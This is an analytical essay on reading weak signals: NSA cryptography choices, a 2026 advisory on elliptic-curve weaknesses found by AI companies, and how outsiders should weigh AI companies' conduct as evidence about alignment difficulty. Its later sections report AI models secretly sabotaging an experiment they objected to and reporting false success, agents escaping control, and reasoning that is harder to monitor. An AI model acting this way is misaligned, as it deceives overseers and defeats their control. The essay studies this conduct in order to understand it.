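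Anthropic published the answer in October 2026 in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number function that the NSA's mathematicians had started with the time on a computer clock. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries and had offered the bounty, rewrote the procedure himself and confirmed the result (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). About half of the valid seeds the procedure produces do not appear among the published curves, and he could not work out why.

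The discovery limits any cheating. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and any of the first 16 valid seeds from each, it would have had only about a billion curves to pick from. It could have expected to find a weak one only if at least about one usable curve in a billion was weak. Koblitz and Menezes thought that even a family of weak curves a thousandth that size could not have stayed hidden.

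The suspicion of sabotage was therefore wrong, and so was the story about the joke. Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular rival that Bernstein designed. Less than seven weeks later he warned that P-256 and Curve25519 were both probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The two positions are consistent, because harmless seeds rule out a trick in choosing the curve but not a weakness that all curves of that size share.

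### Which suspicions held up

| What the NSA did | What outsiders suspected | What came out | Years to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the DES tables unexplained | A hidden weakness | The tables resisted a secret attack | About 20 |
| Favored a short DES key | It could try every key | A civil liberties group did so cheaply | About 20 |
| Revised SHA-0 | It had found an attack | Researchers found one that SHA-1 resists | About 10 |
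| Left the Dual EC constants unexplained | A back door | Leaked documents showed one | 6 |
| Left the curve seeds unexplained | Weak curves chosen on purpose | The seeds came from a clock | Almost 30 |

Outsiders suspected sabotage three times because of unexplained numbers, and were right once. The NSA rarely explains its choices, so an explanation is about as likely to be missing when the agency has nothing to hide as when it has something to hide. Its actions, such as correcting a standard or pressing for a shorter key, were better evidence.

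Koblitz and Menezes argue that the NSA has little to gain from recommending a code with a weakness that others could discover, because Russia or China could then use it against Americans. Only someone who held the secret number could exploit the weakness in Dual EC, and in the 1970s few others could have paid for the machine needed to exploit the short DES key. But any good mathematician might have discovered a family of weak curves or a flaw in the DES tables. This reasoning fits all four suspicions of deliberate weakening, but Koblitz and Menezes already knew how DES and Dual EC had turned out, so only the seeds provided a new test of it.

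### The riddle of 2015

For years the NSA had promoted elliptic curves. At a standards meeting in December 1995, supporters of RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, were casting doubt on the newer method. The NSA's representative left to make a phone call, then came back and announced that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for every US government agency, including the Federal Reserve. In 2005 the NSA published a list of recommended codes, Suite B, that included elliptic curves and left RSA out.

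In August 2015 the NSA changed course and told anyone who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on the move, and to prepare instead for post-quantum codes, which are meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves. The NSA also dropped P-256 from the list, kept P-384, and allowed RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

Koblitz and Menezes collected the theories about this change and asked what else ought to be true if each were correct:

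- Careless drafting. Officials go over every sentence of such a statement, and when companies asked for clarification, the NSA released a version that was much the same.
- The NSA could break post-quantum codes and wanted people to hurry toward them. Foreign cryptographers would probably soon have found the same weaknesses and used them against Americans.
- The NSA could break RSA and wanted people to stay on it. Factoring had seen major breakthroughs while elliptic curves had not, so this was more plausible than a break of elliptic curves, but it was still speculation.
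- The NSA was worried about government agencies that could not afford two upgrades. One of its officials gave this explanation to a company. But the NSA had addressed the public, and it could have limited the advice to government users.
- RSA would hold out longer against quantum computers. The gap would probably be short, because once a machine could break P-384, breaking RSA would mostly be a matter of money.
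- The NSA wanted to lure Russia and China into wasting a fortune on quantum computers. Beria had feared the same kind of trick in 1941.
- The NSA wanted a fresh start after the Dual EC scandal. In that case its technical experts might have had little say, and according to Koblitz and Menezes, NIST was not consulted and even the NSA's own defensive researchers were surprised.

They did not choose between the theories, but only the last one had evidence that most of the others would not have predicted. Some of that evidence came from people they could not name, so readers have to take it on trust.

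Their best argument is that the NSA would have spent heavily on quantum computing if it had believed that it or a rival was close to a working machine. Leaked documents showed that its quantum research was part of a program costing $79.7 million, a very small fraction of its budget. The agency had no reason to expect outsiders to see that figure, so it was unlikely to be meant to mislead them. The documents were about two years old by then, and a budget shows only what officials believed. Still, the inference has held up. More than eleven years after the statement, nobody has announced a quantum computer that can break these codes.

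### The missing curve

Koblitz and Menezes also noticed that dropping P-256 and keeping P-384 would make sense if the NSA had a faster attack. The best general attack outsiders knew of takes a number of steps equal to about the square root of the number of points on the curve. A faster attack might, for example, need only the cube root.

| Curve | Steps with a square-root attack | Steps with a cube-root attack |
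|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 2^128 | About 2^85 |
| P-384 | 2^192 | 2^128 |

Cryptographers call a code 128-bit secure if breaking it takes 2^128 steps, and P-256 was supposed to meet that standard. With a cube-root attack, P-384 would meet it and P-256 would fall far short. The 2015 list included P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Based on the public mathematics, RSA at that size gives about 128 bits of security and P-384 gives 192, but with a cube-root attack on elliptic curves, both would give about 128.

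The conjecture fits the NSA's behavior well, but it was made after the fact, and Koblitz and Menezes also offered a more ordinary explanation. The NSA plans decades ahead, and small improvements in computers and known attacks might have threatened P-256 in that time without any secret discovery. Bernstein and Lange had already published a cube-root attack in 2013, but it required too much preparation to be practical. The conjecture remained one possibility among several for eleven years.

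### The advisory of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum codes. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." It did not name the companies or the systems.

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) went through the accompanying instructions the same day. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, for a family of signatures that includes Ed25519 (which uses Curve25519), and for some older or more specialized methods. For systems that could not yet move to post-quantum codes, it still allowed P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, and 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment required it.

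Valsorda concluded that curves of about 256 bits were vulnerable. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a better quantum method would be no threat without a much better quantum computer, and the NSA mentioned no progress on one. He took a separate government statement denying an "immediate and widespread threat" to be consistent with an attack that few organizations could afford.

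Several people warned against reading too much into the list. Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made a similar objection about P-256, which had been off the list for a decade. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) mentions a January 1 deadline for the NSA's newer list of codes, which might explain the timing. The NSA (2026) had also announced measures against the quantum threat before December, in line with an executive order.

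The table shows what an outsider should have expected the NSA to do under each explanation.

| Explanation | Mention new discoveries by AI companies | Flag P-256 | Still allow RSA for now | Urge a rush to post-quantum codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack on 256-bit curves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New attack on RSA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantum computers nearly ready | No | Yes | No | Yes |
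| Routine reminder before a deadline | No | Yes | Yes | Less urgently |
| Weakness in post-quantum codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the NSA did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kobeissi's objection is correct. Every explanation predicts that the NSA would flag P-256, because it had not approved that curve since 2015, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The case for a problem with elliptic curves comes from the other columns. The NSA said someone had found something, and it kept allowing RSA. Most of the other methods on its list of things to look for are already rare, so smaller elliptic curves are the most likely target.

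The NSA's continued permission to use RSA is strong evidence for a weakness in elliptic curves alone over a weakness in RSA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA would still allow RSA 90 percent of the time if only elliptic curves were weak, and 5 percent of the time if RSA were. Permission would then be 18 times as likely if only elliptic curves were weak. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, goes further in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) and infers that AI systems have made no progress at all on factoring. That inference is too strong, because a modest advance could leave 3,072-bit keys safe for now.

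In December the NSA also accepted a widely available hybrid system, which combines an older code with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. The agency had previously resisted hybrids, and a routine reminder would not explain the change. Valsorda took it as a sign of how badly the NSA wanted people to move to post-quantum codes.

### Distrust of RSA, and bitcoin's fall

Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, told engineers to assume that RSA was affected too. *NSA encryption warning flags elliptic curves as bitcoin hits a two-year low* (Constantin, 2026) presents his advice alongside Valsorda's. Prince might have heard something that Valsorda had not, but *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

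What the NSA had published was a poor basis for distrusting RSA, and the *Financial Times* later reported that the discovery did not affect RSA. Distrusting it may still be a sensible precaution, since a large quantum computer would break it.

Most cryptocurrency wallets rely on elliptic curves, and bitcoin fell to its lowest price in two years. Traders could read the advisory and Valsorda's post, so the fall mainly shows that they took the warning seriously. Anyone who had already read the advisory could learn little from it. A steep fall in October, before any public warning, would have been more informative.

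Bellovin also explains why the NSA's urgency is a poor guide to how worried other people should be. Some of its secrets have to last 75 years or more, and an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them whenever an attack becomes practical. The agency should therefore move early even if the attack is barely feasible. Someone who buys books online has less reason to worry, because the order doesn't need to stay secret for decades.

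### What the two companies confirmed

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their tests of unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in certain codes on which internet security depends, and that each company had made its discovery separately. They described the weaknesses as mathematical ones that "have always existed." They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, whose announcement referred to these discoveries. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

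After the companies' statement, outsiders no longer had to infer that there was a discovery, and they could no longer fully explain the advisory as a routine reminder. The statement is also evidence against a weakness in the post-quantum codes, though outsiders have only the companies' word for that.

Both companies also said that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The move takes engineers away from products, because they have to replace code throughout a company's systems. Hurrying it suggests that people who have seen the attack expect others to find it, or to reduce the resources it needs, fairly soon. But the companies would also have looked foolish if they had supported the government's call and kept their old timetable, which gave them another reason to hurry.

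That week Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum codes, and some readers were alarmed. Bellovin remarks that using that result would require a quantum computer larger than the universe. Anthropic had published the harmless finding and withheld the dangerous one, as a responsible company would. An outsider who judged each code by the published attacks on it would therefore have worried about the wrong code.

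Anthropic told readers on October 16 that the result on the seeds called for no action and that most researchers already trusted the curves. This was a fair comment on the seeds. But if press reports are right, the company found a weakness in elliptic curves that same month, so its calm tone was not evidence that the curves were safe.

### What rests on unnamed sources

The claim that elliptic curves are the weak point still depends on inference and unnamed sources. On December 3 Bruce Schneier, who writes about security, said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken. He added that he did not know the details and that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. They may call a code broken when an attack beats its advertised security level, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

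On December 7 the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) labels the story a rumor, meaning that a credible outlet is relying on unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) adds that the finding does not establish any breach of bitcoin, banks or communications.

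The companies said they had found the weaknesses "separately", which does not quite match a report that OpenAI reproduced Anthropic's result. Two teams finding the same flaw independently would suggest that a third could soon find it too. OpenAI's success is less alarming if its researchers had heard that there was something to find, because knowing where to look makes a search much easier. The companies have not disclosed the exact dates of their discoveries.

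The halt in research is also known only from the press. On November 30 The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. He reportedly feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet." The order was a fair hint that something had happened, because a company whose models had found nothing would have had less reason to give it. Outsiders could not tell from it which code was in danger, because the forbidden subjects included factoring, the problem underlying elliptic-curve codes, and lattices. In the joint statement the companies described new safeguards on their internal models but no general halt, and they defended this kind of research as a way to warn defenders early.

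These reports are easy to double-count. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, observed that vague rumors had become specific within days. That would happen if more insiders were talking, or if people were repeating Valsorda's deduction with more confidence each time. Schneier and the *New York Times* may even have the same source. The *Times* report is better evidence than the rumors because it gives a sequence of events that Valsorda could not have worked out from the advisory.

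Google's conduct supports the same conclusion. Its Chrome team plans to stop trusting P-256 keys at certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, on March 15, 2027. The change will inconvenience many people, so Google must take the problem seriously. But its engineers may just be following the NSA, in which case the plan adds no evidence beyond the advisory.

### What nobody outside knows

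No public source gives the amount of computing the attack needs, which matters more than the word "broken". It might need government-scale computing for each key, or a single huge calculation after which every later key takes little work. Outsiders also don't know whether it works on all curves of about 256 bits or only some. Valsorda believes it affects Curve25519 as well as P-256, but the main sign of this is that the NSA flagged signatures it had never approved, so Garrett's objection applies. Nobody can say how long P-384 will stay secure, because attacks tend to improve.

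We also don't know whether the NSA knew of the attack first. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that it did. The agency dropped P-256 in 2015 and demanded a higher level of security from elliptic curves than from RSA, a pattern that Koblitz and Menezes had found striking. Wang doubts that officials could have been so sure P-384 was safe if they had learned of a surprising attack only weeks earlier, and he concludes that they had studied it for years.

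The December news makes this theory more likely. A cube-root attack, or something like it, was only a conjecture in 2015, and there may now be a real attack that works against P-256 but not P-384. But any gradual improvement in attacks would threaten the smaller curve first, whether or not the NSA knew of it. The agency also allowed P-384 only where post-quantum codes were not yet practical, so it was not vouching for the curve's long-term safety. And for the 2015 theory to hold, the NSA must have had a reason to leave most of the American economy on a curve it knew to be weak, when a foreign agency might find the same attack.

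Wang reads the NSA's old dislike of hybrids as another sign that it knew elliptic curves were weak and saw no point in keeping them. Other critics had suspected the opposite, that the agency wanted people to rely on post-quantum codes alone because it could break those. Bernstein was suspicious enough of the agency's part in the new standards to announce a lawsuit in the cr.yp.to blog post *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022). Valsorda thinks the December concession makes the NSA's own explanation, a preference for simplicity, more believable. The agency's dislike of hybrids fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any of them. An internal NSA document from before 2015 would settle the matter, but the facts about DES took about twenty years to come out.

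## How to add several signals together: the AI companies

If Bruce Schneier and the *New York Times* had the same source for the news about elliptic curves, their two reports were little stronger as evidence than one. The same can happen with signals from a single company. One alarming test result, or one rival's launch date, could lead a safety researcher to quit, delay the next safety report and then cause the company to loosen its framework. These events may therefore not be three independent pieces of evidence that the problem is hard, even if they look that way to an outsider.

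### Why multiplying the ratios goes wrong

In the earlier worked example, insiders get bad news in 80 percent of hard cases and 20 percent of the others. They act visibly half the time after bad news and a tenth of the time without it, so one act has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. An outsider who sees two different acts would be right to multiply 2.33 by itself, getting 5.4, only if the insiders had run a fresh set of tests before each act.

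If both acts respond to the same tests, the chance of seeing both when the problem is hard is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.202. When the problem is not hard, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.1², or 0.058. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.5. As before, the table starts from a 20 percent chance that the problem is hard.

| Acts seen | Ratio from multiplying | Correct ratio | Chance insiders had bad news | Chance the problem is hard |
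|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 70% | 37% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 92% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 98% | 49% |
| Any number | No limit | Below 4 | Below 100% | Below 50% |

After two acts the outsider is already fairly sure what the insiders' tests found, so a third can only confirm it. The combined ratio never passes 4, the limit set by the tests. Multiplying the three separate ratios would put the chance of a hard problem at 76 percent instead of 49 percent.

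Enke and Zimmermann showed in experiments in 2019 that people systematically make this mistake, counting information twice when it reaches them by two routes from one source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper about AI agents that repeat one another, cites this result.

Commercial pressure can mean that acts after the first add no evidence. Suppose that one in five companies without bad news is in a tight race, and that a racing company does each of these things half the time, just as an alarmed company does. Calm companies never do them. The average rate among companies without bad news is still one in ten, so a single act still has a ratio of 2.33. Two acts together, or ten, have the same ratio, because the first act shows that the company is either alarmed or racing, and both kinds go on to act at the same rate.

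### What would raise the ceiling

The limit of 4 applies to one body of evidence. If a second company ran its own tests on its own product and then acted the same way, the outsider could multiply 2.33 by 2.33, and the limit for the two companies together would be 16.

AI companies rarely supply evidence that separate. They train similar models by similar methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of sources has the same correlation ρ between its errors, *n* sources are worth

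*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four companies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6, and a hundred would be worth just under 2. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) puts the limit at 1/ρ, however many experts someone consults.

An outsider who sees two companies do the same thing should ask whether one could have copied the other. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both made their safeguards depend partly on rivals' behavior within a few months of Anthropic's footnote about doing so, and a shared worry about competition explains that well. The UK's AI Security Institute caught models from both OpenAI and Anthropic acting without permission on the internet. Because the models were different, these two results are stronger evidence than one alone, but they are weaker than two independent results because the models were trained in similar ways.

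### Three scenarios for AI safety

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible difficulty of making advanced AI safe into three scenarios:

- Optimistic, or easy. Methods that already exist are largely sufficient. These include training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Failures of safety are then very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
- Intermediate, or middling. Catastrophe is possible, and preventing it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, but focused work can succeed.
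- Pessimistic, or hard. The problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

The company warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful systems. This warning matters more for the calculation than any resignation does.

All the numbers here are judgments. The calculation starts with a 20 percent chance of the easy scenario, 60 percent of the middling one and 20 percent of the hard one. "Alarming evidence" means results inside the companies suggesting that present methods will fail on much more capable models. The chance that insiders have such evidence by now is 20 percent in the easy scenario, 50 percent in the middling one and 80 percent in the hard one.

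The next table estimates how many times more likely each kind of conduct is if insiders have alarming evidence than if they don't.

| Conduct | Cautious | Generous | Grounds for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 1.2 | 2.5 | OpenAI lost far more safety staff in 2024 than usual, but most who explained themselves blamed management |
| Late or missing reports | 1.0 | 1.5 | Two late reports, once published, showed no crossed limits |
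| Loosened frameworks | 1.1 | 2.0 | Anthropic admitted trouble with its tests, but rivals gave it a reason too |
| Racing | 0.8 | 1.0 | Companies race over safe products as well, and near-certain disaster might have stopped some |

Multiplying the generous figures gives 7.5. Multiplying them is itself generous, because it assumes that no common pressure links the four kinds of conduct. The record has a relative probability of 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2, or 6.2, in the hard scenario. The same calculation gives 4.25 in the middling scenario and 2.3 in the easy one. Weighting these by the starting probabilities gives a 29 percent chance of the hard scenario. The cautious figures multiply to about 1.06, which leaves the probability of every scenario almost unchanged.

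| Version of the calculation | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at conduct | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Cautious | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Generous | 11% | 60% | 29% |
| Generous, but pressure links the conduct, so only departures count | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Generous, but the hard scenario still looks like the easy one | 13% | 73% | 13% |

Even the generous version favors the hard scenario over the easy one by only 2.7 to 1. An outsider who forgot that difficulty affects conduct only through a chain of steps would have used 7.5 to 1.

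### The assumption that moves the answer most

Changing the assumption about what insiders could know moves the chance of the hard scenario by 16 points, while changing the ratio for any one kind of conduct from generous to cautious moves it by less than three. In the last row of the table, insiders are no more likely to have alarming evidence in the hard scenario than in the easy one, as Anthropic warned might happen. Alarming conduct then lowers the chance of the hard scenario, because it suggests that the problem is serious enough to be noticed early.

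Several insiders have described their evidence in roughly these terms. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) began as a memo to colleagues at Anthropic, where Hubinger leads a team that tests the company's alignment work. He considers current models fairly well aligned but thinks developers have not yet met the parts of the problem that could be hard. He argues that people can still spot problems by reading through what a model did, but won't be able to do so reliably with systems smarter than they are. In early 2024 he had judged that the greatest danger came from training models to pursue long-term goals in the real world, and put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 20 to 25 percent. Almost two years later he wrote that there had been too little such training to tell whether he was right.

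Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer much the same in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He said that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because the models weren't yet really superhuman.

If they are right, outsiders cannot learn much about the hard scenario by watching people who have not yet reached the hard part. But one of Hubinger's premises, that the misbehavior found by then was easy to detect, has since weakened. After its models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Insiders may now have evidence that they lacked in 2025, so their conduct from late 2026 may deserve more weight than their conduct from 2024.

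The starting estimate matters even more than this. With the same generous figures, someone who starts at 5 percent for the hard scenario, 35 percent for the easy one and 60 percent for the middling one ends at 8 percent for the hard scenario. Someone who starts at 50 percent hard, 10 percent easy and 40 percent middling ends at 62 percent. The two disagree about AI itself, and no list of resignations will resolve that disagreement.

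The invented figures used earlier gave a company's pause a ratio of 10 as evidence that insiders had alarming results. Adding a pause to the generous case would raise the probability of the hard scenario only from 29 percent to 32, because that case is already near its ceiling. In the cautious case, the pause would be the only strong signal and would raise the probability from 20 percent to 30.

### Three readings of the record

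Some people think that insiders know the problem is hard, or ought to. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have held the bleakest version of this view for years. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI will surpass human ability and that very capable systems will pursue goals, probably the wrong ones. They write that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They also point out that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, put the danger above 50 percent in 2024.

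In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) see the summer's incidents as the kind of trouble to expect. They write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, that the company disclosed only part of what had happened at the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that the situation was much worse than the company had implied.

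The late disclosure is a good reason to trust OpenAI's announcements less. It doesn't show that anyone there thinks the problem is unsolvable, since a company would also hesitate to announce an embarrassing lapse that it knew how to fix. Bensinger and colleagues' main argument is about the technology, so readers can assess it without deciding what executives secretly believe.

Others attribute nearly all of the companies' conduct to money and rivalry. On this view, companies rush their reports, weaken their rules and give their safety teams too few resources because a slower company loses, and they would do so whether the problem was hard or merely laborious. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, told Transformer's readers that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks the danger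 depends heavily on effort. He has written that with enough political will and investment, the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent.

This fits most of the record. Leike complained about computing power, not about a proof that nobody could succeed, and Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its general promise to hold models back. It also partly fits the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. More care with the test environments would have prevented the security failure. The other two problems are technical, and money alone might not fix them.

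The commercial reading is not reassuring either. If the middling scenario holds, the outcome depends on how much work the companies do before their models become much more capable, and commercial pressure reduces that work. An outsider who accepts this reading should raise their estimate of the risk without changing their estimate of the difficulty.

A third group treats the warnings as publicity. They note that "too powerful to release" is a flattering description of a product, and that strict rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulation that suited it.

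A public warning is weaker evidence when the company has a motive to exaggerate. But a company seeking publicity for its products' dangers would be unlikely to disclose an incident late and in reassuring terms, as Yudkowsky and colleagues say OpenAI did. Hubinger wrote his memo for colleagues before publishing it, and telling them that current models are mostly fine but the real difficulties lie ahead is not a good way to seek publicity. The publicity motive explains some speeches and perhaps some of the timing, but it doesn't explain canceled training runs well.

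Adrià Garriga-Alonso's departure fits none of these readings. He told Transformer that he had quit his job in AI safety because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, since he expected current strategies to be enough. An outsider who only counted departing safety researchers would have treated his exit as evidence of danger.

### What outsiders can read directly

By late 2026 outsiders had unusually frank technical reports to work from. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside models. He says alignment training "often generalizes poorly", in that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a worse way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier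 Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Other results point toward an easier problem. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. It searched the research literature, proposed training methods and tested them on models. For all ten, it found a fix that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable. But the report also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and a higher score on a known test does not prove that a model will behave well in situations the test doesn't cover.

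In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran models from six developers through simulated jobs. In one, the model worked in an AI laboratory on an experiment it had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. Of the eleven other models, ten never interfered secretly in 200 runs and one did so once, though many interfered openly.

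That contrast is only weak evidence that some developers have found a way to prevent secret sabotage. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they developed this scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might fail just as badly in a scenario developed by testing that model. They also caution that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models.

A rough calculation shows how far such findings can move an estimate. Suppose the chance that alignment training would often generalize poorly is 30 percent in the easy scenario, 80 percent in the middling one and 90 percent in the hard one, and the chance of finding all ten fixes is 90, 80 and 50 percent respectively. Together the two findings change the starting estimates from 20, 60 and 20 percent to 10, 73 and 17. They count against the easy scenario about as much as the whole generous record of conduct does,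 and they make the hard one slightly less likely.

Someone could fairly object that ten fixes for known failures would be just as likely in a hard world, where the fatal failures are ones nobody can yet test for. Raising the likelihood of the fixes in a hard world from 50 percent to 80 raises the probability of the hard scenario from 17 percent to 25. With direct evidence, readers can see what the dispute is about and look for experiments that would settle it, whereas a dispute over why someone resigned usually ends in guesses about the person.

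### What conduct still adds

A reader who has already counted these findings should not also count a resignation over them. Conduct can still hint at unpublished results, and it affects how far to trust the published ones. Lindsey's report, the account of the ten fixes and the assessment of the incidents all come from Anthropic, so outsiders partly have to take the company's word for them. Anthropic has a record of publishing embarrassing things, such as tests it finished late and checks that missed serious misbehavior. That is a reason to give its good news some credit too, though less now that it has investors to please.

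A company's conduct matters most for estimating risk. A technical paper can describe a fix, but whether a company applies it before a release depends on its staff, its schedule and its willingness to wait. The record of loosened rules and late reports is direct evidence about whether companies will do so.

### Looking for companies where nothing went wrong

Most well-known examples of ignored warnings ended badly. People study *Challenger*, *Titan*, Vioxx and Enron because of what happened, and then find the waivers, dismissals and resignations that came before. Companies that dropped a safety rule and went on making safe products are rarely studied.

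Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 50 suffer a disaster. Forty of those 50 (80 percent) had dropped a safety rule beforehand, and so had 380 of the other 950 (40 percent). The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and fewer than one in ten of the companies that dropped a rule had a disaster. Someone who reads only the histories of disasters sees the 80 percent but not the 40 percent, and wrongly concludes that a dropped rule is a powerful warning.

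To correct for this, an outsider has to choose cases by what institutions did, not by how things turned out, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues did with departing directors. For AI, a comparison could start with technology companies that closed teams working on responsible AI. Microsoft laid off one such team in early 2023 and Meta broke one up later that year, and no known catastrophe has followed from either. This is only mildly reassuring, because the danger people fear from advanced AI would come from more capable systems than those companies had then. But it does show that large companies close such teams in ordinary times.

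News coverage selects cases in a similar way. A resignation letter that mentions danger is reported worldwide, while a researcher who leaves because the problem looks easier than expected gets a few lines in a specialist publication.

### Writing predictions down first

Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember the signs. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended judged that ending more predictable than those who weren't. People will likewise see AI companies' late reports as admissions of guilt after a disaster, but as routine paperwork if ten years pass without one.

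The remedy is to record a forecast while the outcome is still open, as the people offering a bounty for the NSA's curve seeds did. In a small prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, traders bet on which of the company's three scenarios it will eventually say is true. In a copy from April 2025, they gave the middle scenario 56 percent, the easy one 11 percent and the hard one 4 percent, with 29 percent on no such statement before 2030. Only seven people had traded, and they were betting on what Anthropic will say, which may differ from the truth. But the forecast is dated, so nobody can later claim to have expected something else.

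Forecasts are most useful where the three readings of the record disagree. The table gives some examples.

| What to watch | If insiders know it is hard | If commercial pressure explains the conduct | If the warnings are publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic ends its pause on releasing new advanced models | Only after new safety results | Soon after a rival's release, whatever the results | Soon after its stock market listing |
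| How the next serious failure comes to light | Checks miss it despite ample time and staff | Checks miss it because the company cut them short | The company announces it early and prominently |
| What happens to warnings that begin to cost sales | They continue | They continue, but releases do too | They fade |

An outsider should attach a probability to each forecast, such as a 70 percent chance that Anthropic resumes releases within two months of a comparable launch by a rival. A simple score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. An outsider who can't average below 0.25 over a few dozen forecasts about AI companies has been reading too much into the companies'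 conduct or misreading it.
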